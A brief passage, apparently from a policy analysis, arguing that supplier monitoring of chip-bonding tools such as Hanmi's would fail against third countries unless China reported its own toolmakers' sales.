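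If Chinese companies succeed in building a good bonder and can export it, a state that Hanmi turns away could buy one in Dongguan or Beijing. Monitoring suppliers would then work against third countries only if China took part and reported its toolmakers' sales.
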